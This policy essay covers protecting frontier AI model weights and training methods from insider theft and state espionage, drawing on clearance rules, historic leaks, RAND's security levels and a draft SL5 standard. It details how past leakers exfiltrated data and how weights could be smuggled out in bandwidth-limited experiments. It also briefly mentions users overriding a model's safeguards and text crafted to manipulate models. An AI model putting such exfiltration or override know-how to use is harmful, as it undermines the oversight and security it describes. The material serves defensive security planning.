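Foreign nationals, including permanent residents, can't get a security clearance. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it gives a non-citizen access to one program, at Secret or below, and ends when the program does. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) also requires that the person have a rare skill the department urgently needs, and that no American who has or could get a clearance be available. The government must also be able to investigate the person's previous ten years, which can be difficult if they spent them in China.

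A brilliant specialist in training large models might qualify for the exception, but it applies to individuals, and a laboratory could not staff a research department with it. A laboratory that moved 1,000 researchers onto a Top Secret network would lose every non-citizen, about 420 people at the share estimated above, and most of the others would wait around eight months for clearance. Some of those excluded would presumably go to its competitors, a few of them abroad, and take their knowledge with them.

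A laboratory working on its own unclassified model doesn't have to apply the citizenship rule, but it has weaker legal powers than the government to investigate its staff. It has good reason to worry about foreign pressure. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens would find it hard to refuse a direct request from their country's security services. He was talking about engineers who live in China. Pressure on a researcher in San Francisco with parents in Shanghai is less direct but can still be serious, even if the researcher became an American citizen last year. The clearance system assesses such cases individually under its guideline on foreign influence, but only for people who meet the citizenship rule.

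A laboratory could judge everyone individually in that way and require the strictest vetting only for the few who can copy weights or change the systems that guard them. The SL5 draft's sensitivity tiers would help decide who those people are.

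## Need-to-know and the record of leaks

Vetting sometimes fails. Wen Ho Lee, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira all held high-level clearances when they took sensitive material from the systems they worked on. Need-to-know rules and compartments are supposed to limit the damage, because someone with access to one subject should be able to steal only material on that subject.

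### How a compartment works

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance and approval for SCI gets a job that involves reports from one foreign source. The analyst's manager has to request access and explain why the work requires it, but the office that owns the information decides whether to grant it. If the office agrees, a security officer briefs the analyst on what the compartment protects and how to handle it. The analyst signs a nondisclosure agreement, which normally lasts for life, and the officer adds the analyst's name to an access list.

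The reports carry a codeword and sit in their own safe, room or section of a network. Software should check the access list before opening a file and record who opened it. Auditors should review those records and take people who have changed jobs off the list. When the analyst leaves, a security officer debriefs them, and they acknowledge in writing that the duty of secrecy continues.

Special access programs protect things like stealth aircraft in a similar way. A program's managers approve each person by name and may require extra vetting and separate accredited rooms. The government acknowledges some of these programs but keeps the existence of others secret, so outsiders don't know what to look for.

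Two-person integrity guards against misuse by the people who have to run the safe or the server. It requires two authorized people, each of whom knows enough to notice if the other does something wrong. US forces apply the rule to nuclear weapons, and custodians apply it to Top Secret encryption keys. It protects against one thief or one careless person, but not against two people working together. Because it roughly doubles the labor, it suits rare, dangerous actions better than everyday work.

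### Weapons codes at Los Alamos

Lee worked in X Division, which designs nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and had the laboratory's strictest security. In 1993 and 1994 its secure and open computers shared a file system. Scientists often did unclassified work on the faster secure side, so the laboratory let them send the results back to the open side through a computer called Machine C.

The transfer relied on the user's own classification of the files. Lee typed a command that declared secret files unclassified, and Machine C let them through. He then copied them to tape on a colleague's computer in another division. The copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, according to *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), the attorney general and FBI director's account to the Senate. He took more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages, including weapon dimensions and simulation codes.

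By 1997 the laboratory allowed scientists to attach tape drives directly to secure machines, and Lee made another tape that way. The FBI had opened a full investigation of him in May 1996, but he kept his access until December 1998, according to *Wen Ho Lee's Continuing Access to Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, a chapter of a Justice Department review. Until August 1997 the FBI had insisted that he keep it. The computer system had recorded his transfers all along, but investigators discovered them only after searching his office in March 1999.

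A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one, and the judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail and apologized for the conditions, which included solitary confinement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) calls the handling of the case inept and lists several missed chances to find the tapes.

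Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and the FBI found no direct evidence that he gave secrets to a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the files as not classified at the time, while Reno and Freeh describe them as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data. The laboratory had apparently kept many of them under a provisional marking for unreviewed computer files.

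The Energy Department halted classified computing at all three weapons laboratories for two weeks in April 1999. It installed hardware barriers between classified and unclassified systems and required two people to approve the transfer of unclassified files from classified computers. It also announced random audits and stricter controls on removable drives (Department of Energy, 1999). In July 2004, after new problems at Los Alamos, it stopped all work with classified removable media across the department (Department of Energy, 2004). Investigators later concluded that the disks reported missing there had never existed and that the laboratory's inventory was wrong.

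### The pressure to share

Compartments can also keep information from people who need it, as became obvious after September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found that agencies had known about parts of the plot but had not put them together. It criticized need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Agencies responded by sharing more. The State Department, for example, made a large collection of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet.

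Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. She needed broad access to reports on Iraq, but SIPRNet also let her read cables from embassies worldwide. In late 2009 and 2010 she copied about 250,000 cables and some 480,000 military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The military had banned flash drives after one infected its networks in 2008, but analysts could still write to CDs, which she used. No alarm went off when one account downloaded so many cables. Investigators identified her only because she told a stranger online, who reported her. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

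The Pentagon then disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers and began installing software to detect unusual behavior. The State Department took its cable collection off SIPRNet, so the analysts the commission had wanted to help also lost access to it.

That was probably more than the leak required. An analyst looking for connections may need to search every cable and read fifty of them, but rarely needs to download them all. Limits on copying would have stopped most of the theft while leaving the cables available to read.

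### Administrators

Snowden was a contractor who maintained computers for the NSA in Hawaii. He removed more than 1.5 million documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), and gave some of them to journalists to expose surveillance programs.

None of Snowden's methods required advanced skills. He used two ordinary downloading tools that NSA provided to administrators, with short scripts that listed the pages to fetch. He used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' network drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to lend him their login credentials. His job involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so the traffic triggered no alerts. NSA Hawaii was moving its staff to terminals without local storage, but it let some people use full desktop computers as terminals to avoid buying new equipment. Snowden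 used this arrangement, which the committee describes as a loophole, to request a desktop computer.

The committee didn't interview Snowden or his co-workers and relied on what the intelligence agencies told it. An essay on Common Dreams (2016) calls the committee's published summary one-sided. That is a good reason for caution about the committee's portrait of his character, but a weaker reason for caution about its account of his downloading methods, which NSA reconstructed from its own computers.

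The committee thought simple measures could have stopped him or greatly reduced the theft, such as disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it and requiring two people for any transfer to a disk or drive. NSA drew up a list of security improvements, but four were still unfinished in August 2016, more than three years after the first disclosures. That year, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited the improvements that dealt with privileged users. According to Government Executive (2017), NSA had introduced two-person access to data centers and machine rooms but hadn't effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorized to transfer data. Requiring two people to enter a machine room does little to stop someone from copying files at a desk, so the two-person rule has to cover the places where data can leave.

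Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was able to leak classified information with less technical power than Snowden had. He maintained computers on JWICS, and his account let him read the intelligence stored there. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat service, in early 2022. At first he typed out passages, but from about January 2023 he took documents home and photographed them. By most estimates, he posted material from hundreds of documents. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

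The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes a unit that had stopped applying need-to-know. Many people thought a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read whatever they could find. Managers encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. On night shifts, crews of three were sometimes alone in the facility, and nobody monitored what they printed.

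Four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, members of Teixeira's unit saw him reading intelligence he had no reason to read, or heard him discuss it in suspicious detail. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop. But three people who knew they had to report him to security officials deliberately held back details, partly because they feared an overreaction.

The Air Force Inspector General also found a flaw in the rules. Most of them make the person who hands over a document responsible for checking that the recipient needs it. On a network, readers find documents themselves, and the author may never learn who they are. In practice, nobody checks whether those readers need a document unless the software does.

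Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels. The Air Force also removed the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). The Pentagon set up an office to improve how it monitors its networks for insider threats.

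### The CIA's development network

The CIA case is the closest of the five to an AI laboratory. Schulte was a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which writes hacking tools on an isolated network called DevLAN. In spring 2016 he stole much of the material on it, and WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covers possession of child sexual abuse images.

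The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) puts the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the CIA didn't monitor DevLAN's users or keep adequate server records. If the upper figure is right, Schulte took more than eight times as much data as a four-terabyte set of model weights.

DevLAN was accredited and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. But the agency hadn't compartmented most of its most sensitive tools, and it had no effective controls on removable media. Developers shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely. The task force blamed a culture that favored creativity and collaboration over security, and recommended separating tools, knowledge and people, with strict need-to-know for each tool.

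The finished versions of the tools were in a DevLAN folder called Gold. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have this folder, because it was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. That is encouraging for anyone protecting model weights, which are about as large, though they now fit on a single drive.

### Leaks that nobody announced

No outsider had to break into any of these systems. Manning (using CDs), Snowden and Teixeira carried material out of the building, and Schulte probably did too. At Los Alamos, Lee used a transfer route that the laboratory had built for legitimate work. Isolation at the outer edge mostly worked in all five cases, but the controls inside it were much weaker than the rules implied.

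However, these cases are a biased sample, because four of the five thefts led to publication, which alerted the government to the losses. A spy who works for a foreign state has a strong reason to keep the theft secret. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. The CIA task force wrote of the agency's own loss that if a state had received the data and kept it secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

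The record is also biased in the other direction, because when a compartment stops someone from reading a file, there is usually no leak to investigate and no public report. The record therefore can't show what fraction of compartments fail. It is better evidence of how they fail, because similar weaknesses recur at different agencies over 30 years: administrators with access to content they don't need, easy copying to removable media, and activity records that nobody checks in time.

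### Who needs the weights?

An AI laboratory can avoid some of these weaknesses by dividing access according to each person's work, because few of its staff need the weights themselves.

| Work | Access needed | Access that can be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Product development and most safety testing | The model's answers, through an interface | The weights |
| Running training jobs | Controls to start and stop jobs, and measures of progress | Permission to copy saved weights |
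| Managing storage | Encrypted files | The keys |
| Managing keys | The keys | The encrypted files |
| Repairing hardware | Machines that have been switched off | Logins and keys |
| Studying or modifying the model's internals | Computation on the weights themselves | In most cases, a copy to take away |

Under this arrangement, a storage administrator who copied files as Snowden did would get only encrypted ones. An AI developer can also enforce the division more easily than an intelligence agency can, because a model's weights are a single asset with few legitimate uses. On JWICS, someone has to decide who needs each of millions of documents on different subjects.

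The SL5 draft puts the accelerators in its weight enclave. Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the accelerators are using them, so the laboratory has to be strictest about who can change the software on those machines. Changing that software and exporting weights are both good candidates for two-person approval. Emergencies are a likely weak point, because an engineer trying to rescue a failed training run will ask for broad access. Giving that engineer permission that expires after a few hours is safer than giving them a permanent administrator account.

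Researchers who inspect or modify the weights are much harder to accommodate. Some study how a model represents a concept, which requires reading the model's internal values. Others retrain part of the model or look for the cause of a numerical fault. They constantly write new code that needs access to the weights. A program that appears only to draw a chart could hide pieces of the weights in the image.

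The laboratory could let researchers run code next to the weights but limit the size of the results they take away. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 11 years to take four terabytes of weights. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, which often reduces a model's ability only slightly, would cut that to less than three years. An attacker who controlled 50 researchers' accounts could take the compressed weights in 20 days, so the laboratory would also need to limit the total that leaves each day.

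The laboratory can't have a second person check every experiment. If 200 researchers each ran ten jobs a day and a review took ten minutes, it would need about 42 full-time reviewers. If it reviewed only the 2% of jobs that read unusually large parts of the weights or produced unusually large results, one reviewer could keep up. The other 98% would depend on automatic limits, and on records and someone reading them. Researchers could also do early work on smaller, less valuable models, although some findings won't carry over to the large one.

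### Ideas about training

A limit on how much data can leave a network does not protect a secret that fits in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines how a laboratory could protect the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper to train. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole a training method, rather than the weights of a single model, could use it to improve every model it built afterwards, provided it had the chips and engineers to do so.

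They find no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal, since some of the most important ideas are very compact. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, including recruited employees and those who talk too freely at conferences. The experts also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as careless former employees and exposed passwords. These are a small group's judgments, not measured rates of theft, but they fit the leak cases well.

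RAND's main answer is compartments. Its example is Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second of RAND's five security levels, the other team's leader sends her a summary of only what she needs. At the third, both teams have codenames and separate nondisclosure agreements, and software records the transfer. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it as hers if it leaked. At the fifth, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team.

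Even the second level would have reduced the harm at DevLAN, and it costs little. The fifth level would ban remote work on protected ideas, limit travel and possibly house staff on site. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether protecting the ideas is worth the expense. That partly depends on how long the ideas stay valuable, since a competitor may discover some of them independently within weeks.

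The September 11 commission's objection also applies here. Research often advances when someone combines two ideas that seemed unrelated, and a manager who controls access to a compartment can't always predict who that person will be. A laboratory should probably put only a few ideas in strict compartments, mainly finished training recipes and techniques that will matter for several generations of models, and let researchers discuss early ideas fairly freely.

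The boundaries also need to apply to AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal one team's secrets to another. The assistant should be able to read only what the person using it may read. Otherwise, it would in effect give every employee administrator access.

Leaks by people who leave are the hardest to prevent. The laboratory can debrief a departing researcher and close their accounts, but the researcher still remembers the recipe and may start work at a competitor the following week.

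## Legal powers that private laboratories lack

A government scientist who changes jobs and then reveals a classified method can go to prison. If a researcher takes an AI laboratory's training recipe to a competitor, the laboratory usually has to sue. In California, where most leading laboratories have their headquarters, a laboratory generally can't enforce a contract that bars researchers from joining a competitor.

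Most physical and technical safeguards need no legal authority. Any company may build to the public SCIF standard, encrypt its links twice, require two people to approve an export of weights, and log every command. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts the government's rules in this way. A company's chief security officer can take the place of the accrediting official, and the company's highest vetting level replaces the clearance. The officer is less independent than the official, because holding up a new data hall delays the officer's own employer.

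Safeguards that involve investigating, excluding or punishing people are harder to copy, and so are those that use the government's own equipment.

### Checking staff

The SL5 draft would have everyone at a laboratory fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months. The laboratory can ask many of the same questions, though disability law restricts questions about mental health before a job offer. The main difficulty is verifying the answers. Federal law (5 U.S.C. 9101) gives government investigators access to criminal records from police and courts, and they can also ask the intelligence agencies to search their files. The Privacy Act generally stops agencies from releasing a person's records without consent, and even with consent, the CIA doesn't have to search its files for a private employer. Lying on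 the government's form is a crime, whereas lying on the company's is normally just grounds for dismissal.

Some of the facts that matter most for espionage may not be in any record a company can buy. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, points out that a company can't tell whether a new employee receives a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization helps companies resist economic espionage.

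California law also makes vetting harder. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that Lyons told senators this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the subject shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. The law also protects applicants from losing a job over a false report, and a blanket exemption for AI companies would remove that protection for their applicants.

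The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even request a lie detector test. Federal agencies may test some contractors' employees, but the Labor Department's rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Exemption for national defense and security* (2023), doesn't let the contractors give the tests themselves. A laboratory can't avoid the ban through its employment contracts, because the Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, allows employees to waive their rights only in a written settlement of a legal dispute. Under a narrow exception, a laboratory investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, could ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test, but it couldn't use tests to screen its staff.

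Private laboratories probably lose little by being unable to require polygraphs. The National Academies concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in security screening, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two while he was spying for Moscow.

### Excluding people by citizenship

Federal law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) bars most employers from rejecting citizens, many permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A defense contractor can therefore limit hiring for classified work to citizens, but a laboratory that did so on its own initiative would probably break the law. The statute doesn't protect people on temporary work visas, but they can still sue over national-origin discrimination, and some courts also let them sue over citizenship discrimination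 under an older civil rights statute.

Export law sometimes requires a laboratory to exclude foreign staff from certain work. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country and may require a license from the Commerce Department. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons under this rule. A laboratory may have to keep a Chinese engineer on a work visa away from controlled material until it gets a license, but the rule doesn't apply to a Chinese engineer with a green card.

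Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. Just Security recommends the same for AI laboratories. One set of arms export rules has a useful test based on "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, and doesn't treat nationality alone as disqualifying. A laboratory that judged everyone by their contacts would face less legal risk than one that judged them by nationality, and would be more likely to notice a US citizen with a hidden foreign employer.

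### Punishing disclosure

Under the Espionage Act, someone who willfully keeps or passes on national defense information without authorization can get up to ten years in prison per count, even if nobody profits. Courts have generally applied the Act to information that the government keeps secret, so a private company's model weights don't obviously qualify.

The main law for private secrets is the Economic Espionage Act. Its maximum sentence is 15 years if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government and ten years otherwise. The larger difference is in what prosecutors must prove. They must show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the secret and that its secrecy gives it economic value. Unless a foreign government is involved, they must also show that the thief meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically. An employee who posted a model's weights online out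 of principle might escape that charge, though prosecutors could try others.

The Act can work against AI espionage. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on 14 counts for stealing trade secrets that included the design of an AI chip. But Lyons says the Justice Department brings only 10 to 20 cases a year, while thousands of thefts occur. The number of thefts is a guess, because companies often keep quiet about them. Civil suits are of little use against a Chinese firm with no assets in the United States.

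Litigation can put a company's secrets at risk. In a patent case brought by the Chinese chipmaker YMTC, a federal court ordered the American firm Micron to hand over 73 pages of printed source code. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a civil case, but a company can only ask the judge to limit who sees the evidence.

### NSA's encryptors

NSA controls Type 1 encryptors and their keys under National Security Directive 42, a 1990 presidential order that put NSA's director in charge of protecting national security systems. A contractor normally gets the encryptors because a government contract calls for them, and must appoint a custodian and account for each device. This is probably the easiest power for a private laboratory to do without, since it can use two commercial encryptors in a row instead.

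### Why a company needs a sponsor

A laboratory can't get its staff cleared just by offering to pay, because a clearance is the government's decision to share its own secrets with someone. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, forbids agencies to grant a clearance solely to let someone move around a controlled area.

A classified contract identifies the secrets the company will handle and the rules for protecting them, which gives DCSA a basis for inspection. Similarly, the official who accredits a SCIF accepts a risk to an agency's intelligence, and a hall that contains only a company's model poses no such risk.

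A laboratory that does classified work can get clearances for the employees who need them for that work. It may prefer those people for sensitive jobs elsewhere in the company, but it learns little about them, because the government shares its decision but not the investigation file.

As an exception to the need for a contract, the Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for some people who run critical infrastructure, so that they can read intelligence about threats to it. A similar arrangement would suit a laboratory's security chief and a few colleagues, but it wouldn't cover a research department.

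### Could the government classify private weights?

Obama's 2009 order on classification covers private information only if the government commissioned or controls it. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so the government can't acquire control of a private model just by taking an interest in it. A model's weights could qualify if an agency paid for the training or the model learned from classified data, but otherwise they almost certainly don't. A president could rewrite the definition, but an executive order mainly directs federal agencies, so forcing secrecy on a company that hadn't agreed to it would probably require an act of Congress.

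The Atomic Energy Act goes further, because it classifies nuclear weapons information automatically. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that this provision may well apply to AI models. The Energy Department's regulations are more cautious, leaving the decision to classify privately generated information to the department's top two officials. Courts have hardly tested how far the Act reaches. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

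If a model could produce a working weapon design, officials might argue that its weights contain Restricted Data. A judge would have to decide whether billions of numbers count as data about a weapon when nobody can identify which of them encode the design. Even if the government won, the Act would apply only because of the nuclear information in the model, so the developer could try to remove that information and release the model. The Act would not protect an equally valuable model that excelled at AI research but contained no information about warheads.

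The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to purely private work. If an agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time, with up to two years in prison for violations. The inventor can claim compensation. But an order requires a patent application, and laboratories usually protect weights as trade secrets. The Act could cover a new training method that a company tried to patent, though a company could avoid an order by not applying.

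In June 2026 the government showed that it can restrict a private model without classifying it. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any country, or to release them to any foreign person, even in the United States. Fable 5 had been public for a few days. The department cited reports that users could override its safeguards and generate cybersecurity threats, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

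Export control is the fastest legal tool the government has used on a frontier model. It can stop a company from sharing weights, but it doesn't help the company find a spy. If the government applied it to an unreleased model, the laboratory could lose the work of many of its researchers overnight.

### Routes to government help

Information sharing would change the least. An agency could check a consenting employee against its files and send the laboratory a recommendation while keeping the evidence secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to set up partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include personnel vetting, threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The deadline passed in early October, but the memorandum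 doesn't require agencies to publish the arrangements.

An employee who lost access this way might never learn why, whereas a person refused a clearance can at least appeal within the agency. The laboratory could also face a discrimination suit and be unable to show the evidence behind its decision. A presidential memorandum can't override the Privacy Act or employment law, so the government and the companies would have to design the checks to comply with both. For the few hundred people with access to model weights, the checks still look like the most useful first step, provided that the agency lets them respond to any concerns about them.

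Congress could remove some of these problems with a new statute. It already requires FBI fingerprint checks for people with unescorted access to nuclear power plants, many of which are private, and it could require them for people who can copy frontier model weights. It could also make stealing such weights a specific crime. Just Security suggests a narrow override of California's disclosure rules for the most sensitive AI jobs.

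Most of the proposals in Congress in 2026 were less direct. One amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have officials plan how to limit the spread of highly advanced AI, possibly drawing on the Energy Department's methods for Restricted Data. Another would give AI contractors voluntary guidance on vetting and insider threats. Senator Jim Banks backed a defense bill provision requiring government AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. That requirement would be less useful if a company had no good way of finding such threats.

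A broader statute that let officials classify private research would face constitutional objections. Algorithms that researchers write down and discuss probably count as speech, and courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech before publication. Model weights may have less protection. An article in Lawfare argues that weights work only as instructions for machines, whereas people also use source code to express ideas to each other. If that is right, the government could more easily forbid a laboratory to publish a model than to publish the method for training it. A company whose research was classified might also demand compensation for losing the use of its property. According to another Lawfare article, AI companies are especially likely to bring such claims because they rely so heavily on trade secrets.

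A classified contract would give a laboratory most of the powers it lacks, including clearances, criminal penalties and NSA's encryptors. But it would have serious drawbacks if it covered the laboratory's main model. The citizenship rule would apply to everyone who worked on it, and the company might be unable to sell the model. Staff would sign lifelong secrecy agreements and have to submit related writing for government review. A company can later lift its own restrictions on what employees publish, but it couldn't lift the restrictions on classified research, and outside experts couldn't check claims about the model's safety.

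The company would also depend on staying in the government's favor. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. A laboratory whose security rested on its contract could lose the contract in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, and in time its clearances and encryptors. A smaller contract, limited to testing or to a government version of a model, would carry less risk but provide less protection.

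The government could instead own the site and hire a company to run it, as it does at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The contractors' employees already hold Q clearances and work under the nuclear secrecy laws. NSPM-11 calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities but doesn't specify who would run them. This is the most proven legal arrangement for isolated computing, but the three laboratories make weapons for one customer and have no commercial product to release. A site like New Carlisle would cost about $10 billion more than the Pentagon requested for its entire "AI Arsenal" program. Congress would have to keep paying for new accelerators, and officials would decide which company could use them and what it could remove from the site.

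For now, federal policy relies mainly on cooperation. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for giving officials early access. It explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. In September six companies signed another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the June order, so a laboratory can't assume it controls its own model just because there is no licensing law.

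## Published designs for isolated AI training

A laboratory that can't get government clearances or NSA's encryptors can still design a secure site using measures it may lawfully adopt, and several groups have published plans for such a site. These plans show what experienced people think is necessary. Nobody has run a frontier training cluster under any of them, so they don't establish whether the measures work or how much research time they would take up.

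### RAND's five security levels

Most of the designs use a five-level security scale from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. The researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and matched the security levels to those estimates.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND calls for |
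|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on guarded servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

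Each level adds requirements to those of the levels below it. By level 4, a laboratory needs a security team of about 100 people. It must also vet everyone with direct access to the weights about as carefully as the military vets people who handle nuclear weapons.

At level 5, RAND gives two options for storing the weights. The first is a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and the disk used to carry data out can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. Total output by all routes, including paper, can't exceed 50 gigabytes a month. The second option is a sealed device that holds the weights and returns the model's answers but has no way to output the weights. RAND expected laboratories to train models on the isolated network and run finished ones in sealed devices, though it knew of no such device in 2024.

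The design requires that nobody work on the system alone. Armed guards protect it around the clock, and staff inspect every device about once a week for drilled holes or swapped cables. People who handle sensitive material get personal protection. Engineers can't plug in an outside device, even to fix a breakdown. The site should meet the government's protection standard for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, though it doesn't need government accreditation. It also needs eight layers of defense, each strong enough to hold if the other seven fail.

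RAND concluded that no laboratory could reach level 5 at the time, and that fully meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft standard for security level 5 (SL5) in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project. Its contributors include senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole document. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things laboratories have to start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Even so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories on their current path will probably automate AI research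 before they reach SL5.

The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can work on the operation for years, spend up to $1 billion on it, and use access that their government has built up over decades. That budget is about 2.5% of the capital cost of the New Carlisle site. The figure may understate the threat because, as RAND points out, a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for.

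The design is meant mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and gets more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. This assumption removes a large obstacle to isolation, because no customers need to reach the models online. A company that still depended on subscriptions would have to serve its customers from somewhere else, probably with older or weaker models.

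The design has an outer network, called the SL5 Network, and one or more inner zones, called weight enclaves. The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside system but can join data centers and offices in different cities. Two encryptors from different suppliers protect each link between sites. The weight enclaves contain the accelerators and storage that handle protected weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.

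### Working with an enclave

A researcher who wants to find out how a protected model represents some concept would first write a program on the outer network and try it there on a less valuable model. The draft forbids interactive coding inside an enclave, so the researcher couldn't adjust the program line by line while looking at the real weights. The enclave's accelerators would run the program only after reviewers had tested it and signed it cryptographically. The results would come back through a link with a hard limit on speed. If the program had a mistake, the researcher would have to repeat the whole process.

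If an experiment doesn't need the protected weights, AI models can write and run it on the outer network without full human review, on confined machines with few privileges.

Even with signatures, an attacker who controls a server might run several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator accept only approved sequences, or merging the operations into larger programs that someone has checked as a whole.

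The accelerators also have to protect the weights from the servers they sit in. They should decrypt data only inside the chip, block the server from reading their memory, encrypt traffic to other accelerators and detect tampering. Current chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the server's main processor to help isolate its memory, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attacks. Chip makers have to include these features in the design before manufacturing starts, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to request them now.

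Everything that enters the network from outside goes to a separate staging area first. Automated filters look for poisoned training data and for text written to manipulate a model, and people review what the filters flag. If the filters flagged one in a thousand documents in a training set of ten billion, and each review took a minute, the reviews would take about 80 person-years. The draft lets a laboratory review a sample instead. According to the draft, even the best filters available can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

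### Five tiers of staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. At the two lowest levels, employees sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. SenL-3 adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts. At SenL-4, staff must also give notice of travel and accept that sensitive operations need two people's approval. Investigators interview these staff and their references. SenL-5 adds special procedures for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

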